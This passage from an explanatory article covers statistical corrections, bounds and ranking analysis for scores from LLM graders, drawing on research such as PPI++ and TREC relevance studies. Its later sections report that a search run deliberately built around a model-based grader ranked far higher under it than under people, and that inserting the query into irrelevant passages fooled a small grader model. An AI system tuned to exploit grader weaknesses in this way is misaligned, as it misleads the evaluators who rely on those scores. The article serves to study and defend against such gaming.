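With the weaker grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than using the human labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores the share of labelled answers that are correct, which is itself an estimate of the true score. PPI and PPI++ use both kinds of information.

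Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They used 10% of the votes in each pairing (41 to 49 votes) as labels. The average width of a 90% interval was 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. But the usual formula gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide from these labels alone, so even PPI++ shows no gain over ignoring the graders. Both graders predicted these votes poorly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

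In large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee fails when there are few labels, because the evaluator has to use the same small sample to estimate the score and to decide how much weight to give the grader. For normally distributed scores and an unlimited number of answers marked by the grader, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between human and grader marks exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 50. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, the graders' correlation with the votes was about 0.14, so PPI++ would start to help at roughly 49 labels.

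Mani and colleagues also found that the interval tends to be too narrow when the evaluator uses the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the interval. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on each half for use on the other, and averaging the two results. The grader then needs a somewhat higher correlation to be worth using.

Even so, a PPI++ interval is far more likely to contain the true value than one based on the grader alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested both kinds of interval on machine translations that people had already scored, estimating the difference between two systems' average scores. With the grader GEMBA alone, the 95% intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The PPI++ intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower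 than intervals based on human scores alone.

### What each correction assumes

Correction methods make different assumptions about the labelled answers, which matters when an evaluator reuses old labels. PPI and PPI++ are designed for labels from a random sample of the answers under test. Ordinary PPI also stays unbiased with labels from other answers if the average difference between human and grader marks is the same for both sets, but this is generally not enough for PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled sample as on the test.

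Suppose the labels come from an earlier test with a true score of 25%, the new test has a true score of 50%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both. The grader passes 45% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones. PPI adds the old gap between the true and raw scores, −20 points, to the new raw score and gives 40%. PPI++ relies more heavily on the old human labels and gives about 32%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 50%, the true score. Lee and colleagues simulated labelled samples with true scores from 25% to 75% and a test score fixed at 50%, and found that PPI was biased whenever the two scores differed, while Rogan–Gladen was not.

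PPI and Rogan–Gladen can both give wrong scores if the grader's error rates change. Suppose the true score is 50% on both the old and new tests, but wrong answers on the new test are more convincing and the grader's specificity falls to 0.6. The grader now passes 65% of the answers. With the old labels, PPI gives 55% and Rogan–Gladen gives 58%. Rogan–Gladen is further off because dividing by J magnifies the change in the pass rate.

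Fiedler shows that if the labels come from a test with a different base rate, PPI++ is unbiased only when λ equals 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example with old labels from a test with a true score of 25%, this gives 25 + (60 − 45) / 0.6 = 50%. The large λ makes the estimate robust to a changed base rate but sensitive to everything else.

A grader's error rates can differ greatly from one system to another. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Fiedler found that the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions the figures were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. Fiedler recommends measuring J on each system before sharing labels between systems, which requires some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

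An evaluator who can label a random sample of the current test's answers should therefore use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is better when only old labels are available and there is good reason to think the grader's error rates haven't changed. PPI++ also relies on random sampling, which the evaluator can guarantee by design, whereas Rogan–Gladen relies on that assumption about error rates.

### When a grader beats using the labels directly

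Lee and colleagues compare two ways of using the same number of labels. The evaluator can take the share of labelled answers that people marked correct, or use the labels to correct the grader's marks on an unlimited number of other answers. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and there are many labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction is at least as precise when:

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

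The left side is the variance of a single human label, and the right side is the variance that each label leaves in the corrected score. The left side is never more than 0.25, so the condition can hold only if q is at least about 85.4%. At that value, the correction is as precise as labels alone only when the true score is 50%. When q is 90%, the correction is more precise for true scores between about 17% and 83%, and when q is 95%, for those between about 6% and 94%. Outside these ranges, labels alone are already quite precise. For example, with a true score of 95%, 200 labels give an estimate within about three points.

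Whether a grader meets the condition depends on the task as well as the grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B, and none met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker graders. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to instructions, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition for estimating GPT-4's win rate.

The 85.4% threshold applies only to the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it isn't a minimum standard for graders in general. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 80% and the true score is 50%, Rogan–Gladen needs 78% more human labels than human labelling alone to reach the same precision, whereas PPI++ needs 36% fewer. The threshold also assumes that the evaluator buys new labels for each test. If the evaluator already has labels from earlier tests and the error rates have not changed, a grader below the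 threshold can still save money.

### How correlation determines the saving

With many labels and unlimited graded answers, the share of labels that PPI++ saves equals the squared correlation, ρ², between human and grader marks. If ρ² is 0.4, the evaluator needs 40% fewer labels for the same precision, which makes each label worth 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 ordinary ones. For yes-or-no marks:

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

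where p is again the raw score. Because only the square matters, Gao and colleagues point out that even a grader whose marks tend to fall as human marks rise can save labels. A grader that is consistently ten points too generous on a numerical scale loses nothing either.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) turns this relationship into a rule for planning a study. Suppose an evaluator would need 200 human reviews without a grader, and a pilot suggests that ρ² is 0.7. Then 65 human reviews and 2,000 answers scored by the grader would give the same precision. However many answers the grader scores, the evaluator would still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human reviews to reach that precision. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the study will be less precise than planned.

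A ρ² of 0.7 is hard to reach, since a yes-or-no grader needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 92% when the true score is 50%. Graders that predict human preferences often agree with people much less. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). If wins and losses were equally common and equally hard to predict, ρ² would be about 0.13, and the grader would save only about 13% of the labels.

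People can label slightly fewer answers overall if they label more of the ones that the grader handles worst. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half of the answers and 0.3 for the other half. Under the best plan, people label 33 answers from the easier half and 61 from the harder half, 94 in all, while an even split would take about 101. The largest reduction from this technique among Kim's examples was 12.9%.

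### The factor-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, with yes-or-no marks, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the grader's agreement with the reference labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's true score. They also prove that no unbiased method using only the two sets of marks can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. Under that condition on agreement, the corrected estimate can therefore be at most as precise as one from twice as many labels alone, however many answers the grader marks.

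The condition is easier to understand if the grader is compared with one that passes every answer. That grader's agreement rate equals the system's true score. A real grader that agrees no more often must fail at least as many correct answers as incorrect ones, so at least half of the answers it fails are correct.

Suppose the system gives 100 answers, of which ten are wrong. The grader fails all ten but also fails ten correct answers, so its agreement is 90%. Its sensitivity is 80/90, or 0.89, and its specificity is 1, so J is 0.89. Then ρ² is 0.79 × 0.09 / 0.16, or 0.44, and 100 labels are worth about 180. The grader would be even less useful if it missed some of the wrong answers. The value of the 100 labels approaches 200 only as the system's failures become very rare.

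High agreement does not guarantee that a grader reduces the number of human labels needed. A grader that passed a random 90% of this system's answers would agree with the labels 82% of the time, and its raw score would be right on average. But its correlation with the labels would be zero, so it would save no labels. The evaluator wouldn't know that the raw score was right, and checking it would take as many labels as estimating the true score directly. Dorner and colleagues prove that such cases exist at every level of agreement that is at least 50% and below 100%.

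They then calculated the largest possible gain on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, graders such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B answered the questions themselves and marked other models' answers against their own. The gain stayed below a factor of two, and often well below it, except when leading models of the time graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the set of chat questions, the gain with GPT-4 as the grader came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it, even when the graded models were much weaker than GPT-4.

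A grader gives more information if it reports its confidence instead of a plain pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to the evaluated model's answer. The gain increased in every case. It slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the grader. Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor-two limit on PPI++ still holds for such scores under a similar condition. Labelling different types of answer at different rates rarely added more than a factor of two either.

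These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the grader compares with the system it grades. The experiment on MMLU is less representative of current practice, because the graders had no answer key. For many tasks, grading is easier than answering, for example when the grader has a reference answer or can run a program to see whether it works. The grader can then agree with the labels more often than the system succeeds, and the limit no longer applies. Dorner and colleagues show that if a grader's error rate is ε times the system's, the gain can be as large as 2/ε. Suppose a system has a true score of 90% and the grader gives the wrong verdict on 2% of its answers. Then ε is 0.2, and the gain can be as large as a factor of ten. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 98%, the actual gain is about five.

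The gain from using a grader can shrink as the systems it grades improve. The fire-safety grader that compared answers with official replies gave the wrong verdict on 11.7% of answers, while the system it graded was wrong on 28%. Its ρ² was about 0.57, so with PPI++ each human label would have been worth about 2.3 labels used alone, even though the raw score was almost ten points too low. If the grader kept its sensitivity and specificity but graded a system with a true score of 95%, ρ² would fall to about 0.21 and each label would be worth only about 1.3.

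## Bounding the error when the grader's accuracy is only roughly known

To correct a score, an evaluator needs human labels from the current test or error rates that can be trusted. An evaluator who has neither may still know roughly how accurate the grader is, for example that it marks at least 80% of incorrect answers as wrong. With that, they can calculate a range for the true score, which may be enough to answer their question.

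*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) bounded infection rates this way early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody knew exactly how accurate the tests were or how the people tested differed from everyone else. The resulting bounds on the fatality rate already ruled out the "flu-like" values some people were suggesting. Stronger assumptions about who took the tests made the bounds much tighter but less credible.

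### Bounds from agreement alone

If a grader agrees with the correct labels on at least a fraction r of answers, the true score lies within 1 − r of the raw score. The fire-safety grader passed 62.1% of answers and agreed with the correct labels on 88.3%, so the true score had to be between 50.4% and 73.8%. The score from the human ratings was 72.0%, near the top of that range.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the raw score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. It is too high by that amount when every grading mistake passes a wrong answer, and too low by that amount when every mistake fails a correct one. If the two kinds of mistake partly cancel, the error is smaller. The score also cannot be too high by more than the share of answers that are wrong, or too low by more than the share that are correct. For example, a grader cannot overrate a system with a true score of 95%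 by more than five points.

A grader with agreement rate r could overrate one system by as much as 1 − r and underrate another by the same amount. Agreement therefore guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is ten points when agreement is 95%. Leading systems often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues conclude that ordering them safely would take more than 99% agreement on every system. This is a worst case, and the errors on two systems may well be similar, but we can't tell that from agreement alone.

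### Bounds from sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a grader passes 62% of a system's answers, and the evaluator is confident that its sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.80 and 0.90. The true score is lowest if the grader rejects few correct answers and accepts many incorrect ones, so the lower limit combines the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity. The upper limit does the reverse. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives:

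lowest true score = (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.75 = 56%

highest true score = (0.62 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.75 = about 69%

The evaluator can conclude that the system is right more than half the time, but not that it is right more than 60% of the time. Agreement alone would not support even the first conclusion, because these ranges allow agreement as low as 83%, in which case the true score could be anywhere between 45% and 79%.

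The calculation treats the raw score as exact. If the score comes from 1,000 answers, it has a margin of error of about three points either way, and including that widens the range to between 52% and 73%. The range isn't a confidence interval around an estimate, because the calculation gives no reason to think values in the middle are more likely than values at the ends.

Sometimes an evaluator knows only minimum values. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive the bounds for that case. If the raw score is p, sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, the true score θ satisfies:

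(p + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ p / a

A lower limit below 0 becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. With a minimum sensitivity of 0.85 and a minimum specificity of 0.80, the true score is between 52.5% and 73%. For yes-or-no marks, no method can narrow these bounds without more information. Of the two minimums, only specificity affects the lower limit, so an evaluator who wants to show that a system is right more than half the time needs to check only how the grader treats incorrect answers.

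With no minimums on the grader's accuracy, any raw score is consistent with any true score. A raw score of 62% could come from a grader that passes 62% of correct answers and 62% of incorrect ones. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that repeating the prompt or adding more graders does not solve this. Assuming that the grader passes correct answers at least as often as incorrect ones does not solve it either, because the two rates could still be equal.

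One example applies the bounds to 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. The expert labels implied that its sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its specificity at least 82.3%, which puts the share of toxic responses between 47% and 74%. Claude-2 caught only about a third of the toxic responses, and its labels gave a range of 11% to 91%. Combining the ranges from GPT-4, Claude-2 and GPT-4 Turbo gave no narrower a range than GPT-4's alone.

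If 1,000 new labels were available, it would be better to estimate the toxic share directly from them, to within about three points, than to use them for these bounds. Using the labels to set maximums as well as minimums would have narrowed GPT-4's range to roughly 60% to 70%, which is still wider than the range from the direct estimate. Bounds are most useful when the evaluator already has evidence about the grader and cannot get labels for the current test.

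### How bad the grader would have to be

An evaluator can also work backwards from the conclusion and ask how inaccurate the grader would have to be to overturn it. This is a **tipping-point analysis**. For a raw score p, a sensitivity s and a claim that the true score exceeds t, the claim fails once specificity drops to:

1 − (p − s × t) / (1 − t)

With a raw score of 62%, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a claim of "more than half", this is 1 − (0.62 − 0.475) / 0.5 = 0.71. The grader would have to pass 29% of incorrect answers before the true score fell to 50%. The table gives the tipping points for other sensitivities:

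| Sensitivity | Specificity at which "more than half" fails | Specificity at which "more than 60%" fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The claim "more than half" holds for any sensitivity if specificity is above 0.76. The claim "more than 60%" is much more fragile. With a sensitivity of 0.95, it fails at a specificity of 0.88, which the evaluator considered plausible.

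Reporting tipping points lets readers judge a conclusion without accepting the evaluator's ranges. For example, they can see that the claim "more than half" would still hold with a specificity of 0.75 and a sensitivity of 0.95, but might not if the specificity were 0.65.

### Where the ranges come from

The best source of evidence about a grader's error rate is a labelled sample of similar answers, but a grader can make no errors on the sample and still make some elsewhere. If it wrongly passes a share e of incorrect answers, the probability that it makes no mistake on n of them is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. So an evaluator who sees no errors on n labelled incorrect answers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 answers and 1% for 300.

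For specificity, n counts only the incorrect answers. If 90% of the answers in a sample of 200 are correct, only 20 are incorrect, and a grader that marks all 20 as incorrect could still have a specificity as low as about 86%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the limits on sensitivity and specificity both hold needs to use about 3.7/n for each instead of 3/n. When the grader makes errors on the sample, the Clopper–Pearson method, which Chen, Rambachan and Tamer use for their minimums, gives the corresponding limit.

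A few labels can be enough to rule out a distant tipping point. A grader with a specificity of 0.71 would correctly fail nine incorrect answers in a row less than 5% of the time, so a grader that fails all nine would support "more than half" in the example. But a grader with a specificity of 0.85 would fail all nine only 23% of the time. With 50 incorrect answers, the evaluator could allow up to eight wrong passes, and the grader with a specificity of 0.85 would stay within that limit about two times in three.

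This saves work only if the evaluator already has a suitable set of incorrect answers, perhaps from an earlier test. Finding 50 incorrect answers by labelling a random sample from the current test would take about 130 labels, and those labels would usually be enough to show directly that the true score is above 50%.

Fallible human labels are another reason why an evaluator may know the grader's error rates only as ranges. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the possible values of sensitivity and specificity are then linked, and that ignoring the link makes the bounds wider than necessary. Suppose half the answers in a large labelled sample are truly correct, which the evaluator can work out if the people's error rates are known, and the grader passed 52.5% of the sample. Then:

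0.5 × sensitivity + 0.5 × (1 − specificity) = 0.525

Sensitivity must therefore be 0.05 higher than specificity. If sensitivity is 0.95, specificity must be 0.90, which rules out the value of 0.80 that gave the lower limit of 56%. For a new test with a raw score of 62%, the true score is now between 61% and 65%, which supports the claim "more than 60%".

Evaluators may also rely on general experience. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of knowing that a GPT-4 grader typically catches more than 80% of failures on similar tasks. This is weaker evidence because, as Fiedler found, a grader's accuracy can differ greatly between systems.

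### Using the ranges to improve an estimate

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use ranges to produce a single estimate instead of a lower and an upper limit. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, combines a small labelled sample with a large number of outputs that only the grader has marked. It looks for the failure rate θ, the share of failures that the grader flags (s) and the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags (f) that together make the observed marks most probable. These values maximise:

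n₁₁ log(θs) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − s)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + m₁ log(q) + m₀ log(1 − q)

The four n terms count the labelled outputs. In each subscript, the first digit is 1 if people called the output a failure, and the second is 1 if the grader did. Of the remaining outputs, the grader flagged m₁ and did not flag m₀. The probability that it flags an output is q = θs + (1 − θ)f.

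With few labels, the maximum can fall at implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict s and f to ranges calculated from the labelled sample. Each range is a 75% credible interval, which contains the rate with 75% probability if every value was equally likely beforehand. For example, if the grader flagged 18 of 20 failures, s must be between about 0.78 and 0.94. More labels make the ranges narrower.

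Shen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on two sets of online comments that small models had classified as toxic or hateful, and on the safety of answers from the model Alpaca-7B. The method's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true failure rate) was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. A version that handles outputs separately according to the grader's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The reductions were largest when labels were scarce.

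The method did badly in some simulations with rare failures. In one, the true failure rate was 1%, the grader was right 99% of the time on both types of output, and there were 25 human labels. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 12 percentage points, whereas the 25 labels alone would have given about two. The average estimate was only 2%, so a few very wrong estimates must account for most of the error.

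A 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time, so the method accepts some bias in exchange for less variation between samples. This can suit someone who wants the best single estimate, but the method does not guarantee that the true score is above or below a particular value. The mathematical analysis also covers only error rates fixed at single values, not ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

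### When the assumed ranges are wrong

If the true error rates fall outside the assumed ranges, the bounds can exclude the true score. Suppose the grader in the 62% example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75, which is below the assumed minimum of 0.80. The true score is then 0.37 / 0.70, or about 53%, which is below the calculated lower limit of 56%. "More than half" is still correct because specificity is above its tipping point of 0.71. Grading more answers would not reveal the mistake and would make the wrong range look more precise. Error-rate ranges from an old test can become wrong if the new answers are harder to grade or if developers have optimised them against the grader.

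Feng, Shen and colleagues examine the same risk in a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. They restrict the grader's estimated error rates to assumed ranges, which makes the test more likely to approve a system that meets the limit, especially with fewer than 50 labels. Some of these ranges extend only 1% to 5% either side of the grader's true rates, which an evaluator would not normally know. They warn that if the true rates lie outside the ranges, the test may approve unsafe systems more often than intended, and they recommend the method only to evaluators who are highly confident in their ranges.

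For constrained maximum likelihood, Shen and colleagues calculate the effect of fixing the grader's error rates at slightly wrong values. The bias in the estimated failure rate is proportional to:

θ × (error in s) + (1 − θ) × (error in f)

When 5% of outputs are failures, a one-point error in f matters 19 times as much as a one-point error in s. Collecting more labels and grader marks in the same proportion does not remove the bias these errors cause. When labels are few, restricting f and s to slightly wrong values can give a better estimate than leaving them unrestricted, because it reduces random variation, but with enough labels the unrestricted estimate is better.

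The grader's marks sometimes show that the range assumed for its accuracy is wrong. If its sensitivity is at most 0.95 and its specificity is at most 0.90, it must pass between 10% and 95% of a large set of answers, so a raw score of 5% would contradict those limits. Minimums alone never conflict with the raw score of a single yes-or-no grader, but the minimums for two graders can conflict with each other. Suppose one grader passes 80% of the answers and is assumed to have a specificity of at least 0.90. The true score must then be at least 78%. If a second grader passes 50% of the same answers and is assumed to have a sensitivity of at least 0.90, the true score can be at most 56%, so at least one of the two minimums must be wrong.

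Chen, Rambachan and Tamer provide a formal version of this check that allows for sampling error. It can detect that a group of graders has stopped distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but it cannot confirm that the assumed ranges are right. If both graders had become equally lenient, their raw scores would have risen together and might not have conflicted.

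## Comparing and ranking systems with an imperfect grader

Evaluators often want to know which system is better rather than exactly how good each one is, such as when a developer chooses between two models or a leaderboard ranks twenty. A grader can get the scores wrong and still rank the systems correctly. This depends largely on whether its error rates are the same for each system.

### How even errors shrink differences

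Suppose a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems. Each raw score is then J × true score + (1 − specificity), where J is again sensitivity + specificity − 1. The last term is the same for both systems and disappears when we subtract one score from the other:

difference in raw scores = J × difference in true scores

As long as J is positive, the better system will have the higher raw score on average. If system A has a true score of 60% and system B has 65%, a grader with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 gives them 66% and 69%. Both scores are too high and B's lead shrinks from five points to three, but B is still ahead.

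A smaller lead takes more answers to distinguish from chance. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so with a J of 0.6 an evaluator needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many answers as with a perfect grader. The exact figure also depends on how much the individual marks vary. For an 80% chance of detecting B's lead at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 1,470 answers from each system with a perfect grader and about 3,820 with this one, which is 2.6 times as many.

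Grading errors can increase the number of questions needed even more when both systems answer the same questions, as they do on most benchmarks. With a perfect grader, comparing the systems question by question reduces the number needed, because many questions are easy or hard for both. Random grading errors remove much of that benefit. Suppose both systems are right on 55% of the questions, only B is right on 10% and only A is right on 5%. A perfect grader needs about 460 questions to detect B's lead. The imperfect grader needs about 2,820, or six times as many, if its errors on the two answers to a question are independent. Grading that many answers may be cheap, but a benchmark with 500 questions is too small.

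### How uneven error reverses the order

Error is uneven when the grader's error rates differ between the systems being compared. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 on both systems, but its specificity is 0.75 on A and 0.90 on B, perhaps because A's wrong answers are more convincing:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 60% | 65% |
| Correct answers that the grader passes | 54% | 58.5% |
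| Incorrect answers that the grader passes | 10% | 3.5% |
| Raw score | 64% | 62% |
| Agreement | 84% | 90% |

The grader now wrongly ranks A ahead of B, even though it is more accurate on both systems than the grader in the previous example, which ranked them correctly with 82% agreement on A and 83% on B. An evaluator who chose between the two graders by agreement would pick the one that gets the order wrong. Grading more answers would make the problem worse, because with 10,000 answers from each system, A's false lead would be statistically significant.

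Whether the ranking is right depends on how the bias (the raw score minus the true score) differs between systems. Here the bias is +4 points on A and −3 on B, so B's true lead of five points becomes 5 − 3 − 4 = −2. Dorner and colleagues point out that a bias shared by all systems leaves the ranking unchanged. They also prove that, with enough data, the ranking will be right if the bias on every system is smaller than half the smallest gap between any two systems' true scores. For a five-point gap, that means a bias of less than 2.5 points in either direction. Given the earlier bound of 2(1 − r), agreement alone can guarantee this only when it is very high.

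The closer the systems are, therefore, the more even the grader's errors need to be. In the example, B stays ahead as long as the grader's specificity on A is above 0.80. A ten-point difference in specificity is enough to cancel B's five-point lead, but it would matter little if B led by thirty points.

### Rankings of search systems

Search engine researchers have studied this problem for decades. At NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), teams submit "runs", the lists of documents their search systems return for a set of queries. The organisers score the runs using relevance labels from human assessors.

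Assessors often disagree about relevance. One measure of their agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) lists an overlap of 0.30 in an early study by Lesk and Salton and 0.49 in a later one by Burgin.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether such disagreement changes the ranking of systems. NIST had three independent sets of judgments for 48 queries from the fourth TREC. Voorhees ranked the runs using different combinations of these judgments and compared the rankings. NIST reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938, so two rankings ordered only about 3% of pairs differently on average. The sixth TREC was the source of the earlier example, in which two sets of human labels had a kappa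 of only 0.52 but a tau of about 0.90.

The likely explanation is that the assessors' differences were fairly even across systems. A strict assessor lowers every system's score, and idiosyncratic judgments of single documents tend to cancel out over many queries. Model-based graders would rank systems just as well if their errors were spread as evenly across systems.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested this at TREC in 2024, where 19 teams submitted 77 runs. The grader, UMBRELA, had GPT-4o grade each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). NIST's assessors independently graded the passages for 27 of the 301 queries. The researchers scored the runs by nDCG@20, which considers the first 20 results and gives most credit for putting the most relevant ones at the top. The rankings from UMBRELA's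 grades and the human grades had a tau of 0.89, or 0.94 when the measure covered the first 100 results.

The high correlation came from averaging over queries. On a single query, tau averaged only 0.55, so the two rankings ordered about 22% of pairs differently. Tau averaged 0.77 for random sets of nine queries and 0.81 for sets of 18. Having people filter or edit the grader's marks brought no clear improvement. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the grader could replace human assessors for scoring runs in evaluations of this kind.

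Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, replied that a few very weak systems can inflate tau, because any grader can tell them from the rest. When they recalculated tau for only the systems that human assessors had scored highest, it fell to 0.51 among the top 20 and 0.56 among the top 15. Among the top 20, the grader and the assessors ordered 24% of pairs differently. The grader ranked the assessors' top system sixth, and the assessors ranked the grader's top system fifth.

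The top 20 runs account for only about 7% of all pairs of runs but roughly 30% of the pairs that the grader reversed. The grader is therefore reliable enough for weeding out poor search systems, but not for showing that a new method beats the best existing ones.

This drop does not show that the grader's errors were uneven, because the best systems have similar scores and even random errors will often change their order. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences may be noise, since people judged only 27 queries. Two human assessors might also have disagreed more about the top 20 than about the whole field. Neither paper has the data to check this, because Upadhyay and colleagues did not have the time or money for a second set of human judgments.

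Clarke and Dietz cite separate evidence of uneven error, an experiment by Balog and colleagues in which model-based graders clearly favoured search systems that use a language model to rank their results. One such run, which a team had deliberately built around a model-based grader, ranked fifth when UMBRELA graded the runs and 28th when people did.

### Inflated grades and newer test collections

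Model-based graders tend to give higher relevance grades than people do. At TREC in 2024, UMBRELA and the assessors both graded 263 passages as perfectly relevant, but UMBRELA also gave that top grade to 384 passages that the assessors had put one level lower. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the same scale of 0 to 3, the models gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher grade than people had, and 5% to 12% a lower one. Their confidence was about as high for wrong grades as for right ones, so an evaluator could not have used it to filter out the mistakes.

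Inflation that affects every system equally need not change the ranking, but Yu and colleagues found that it depended on superficial features of the text. Summarising a passage lowered its grade even when another model judged that the meaning was the same. When they inserted the query, such as "do goldfish grow", at the start of irrelevant passages, Gemma-3-4B graded most of them perfectly relevant, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were less affected. A search system that favours long passages, or ones that repeat the query, could therefore gain more from the inflation than its rivals. Yu and colleagues did not rank any systems, so their results show how uneven error could arise but not how often it changes a ranking.

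Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, did test rankings, using a new collection of 14,469 legal documents in Brazilian Portuguese. Four auditors from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts judged the relevance of documents to 46 queries on a scale from 0 to 2. Three models then graded the same documents with two prompts each, one asking only for a grade and the other asking for a reason first. The researchers used each set of grades to rank 15 search systems and compared the result with the ranking from the combined human grades. Three of the six graders show how weakly accuracy and ranking were related:

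| Grader | Average error | Average distance from the human mean | Tau (nDCG@10) | Tau (MRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grade only | +0.08 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini, grade only | +0.47 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sabiazinho-4, reason first | +0.52 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MRR depends only on how high the first relevant document appears. DeepSeek's grades were the closest to the human grades, but they produced the least accurate ranking of the six by nDCG@10. Sabiazinho-4 was the most generous grader, and its ranking was among the best.

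The differences in tau are small. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, so a tau of 0.81 means about ten pairs are reversed, and a tau of 0.92 means about four are. Eight of the systems were variants of one keyword-search method, and most of the confidence intervals extended below 0.9. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that inflated grades can preserve a ranking than it does that one of these graders ranks systems better than another.

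The choice of measure also affected the result. When the researchers scored systems by the number of relevant documents in the first ten results, or by the share of all relevant documents found there, the graders' taus were between 0.77 and 0.87. Queries averaged only about 6.5 relevant documents, so one changed grade could move a system's score considerably.

Individual auditors did not always do better than the models. By nDCG@10, the rankings from two of the four auditors had a tau of only 0.54 with the combined ranking. However, those two left 87 and 99 of the 812 query-document pairs unjudged, which probably made their rankings worse, so this comparison makes the models look better than it should.

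Other work finds that accuracy on individual items is a poor guide to ranking. Arabzadeh and Clarke compared several ways of using GPT-4o to judge relevance. When GPT-4o chose the better of two documents, it matched the human order for 91% of the clearest pairs. UMBRELA's grades matched it for 79%, although ties lowered that figure. But on runs from TREC in 2021, UMBRELA's grades ranked systems better, with a tau of 0.89 against 0.82. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Collection of LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements*, collected 42 sets of model-made labels for one test collection and found that many preserved the ranking of systems even though some were much more generous than others.

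### When the grader is weaker than the systems

A grader that marks answers by comparing them with its own can rank systems in exactly the reverse order. Dorner and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers, when every system gets right all the questions the grader gets right, plus some that the grader gets wrong.

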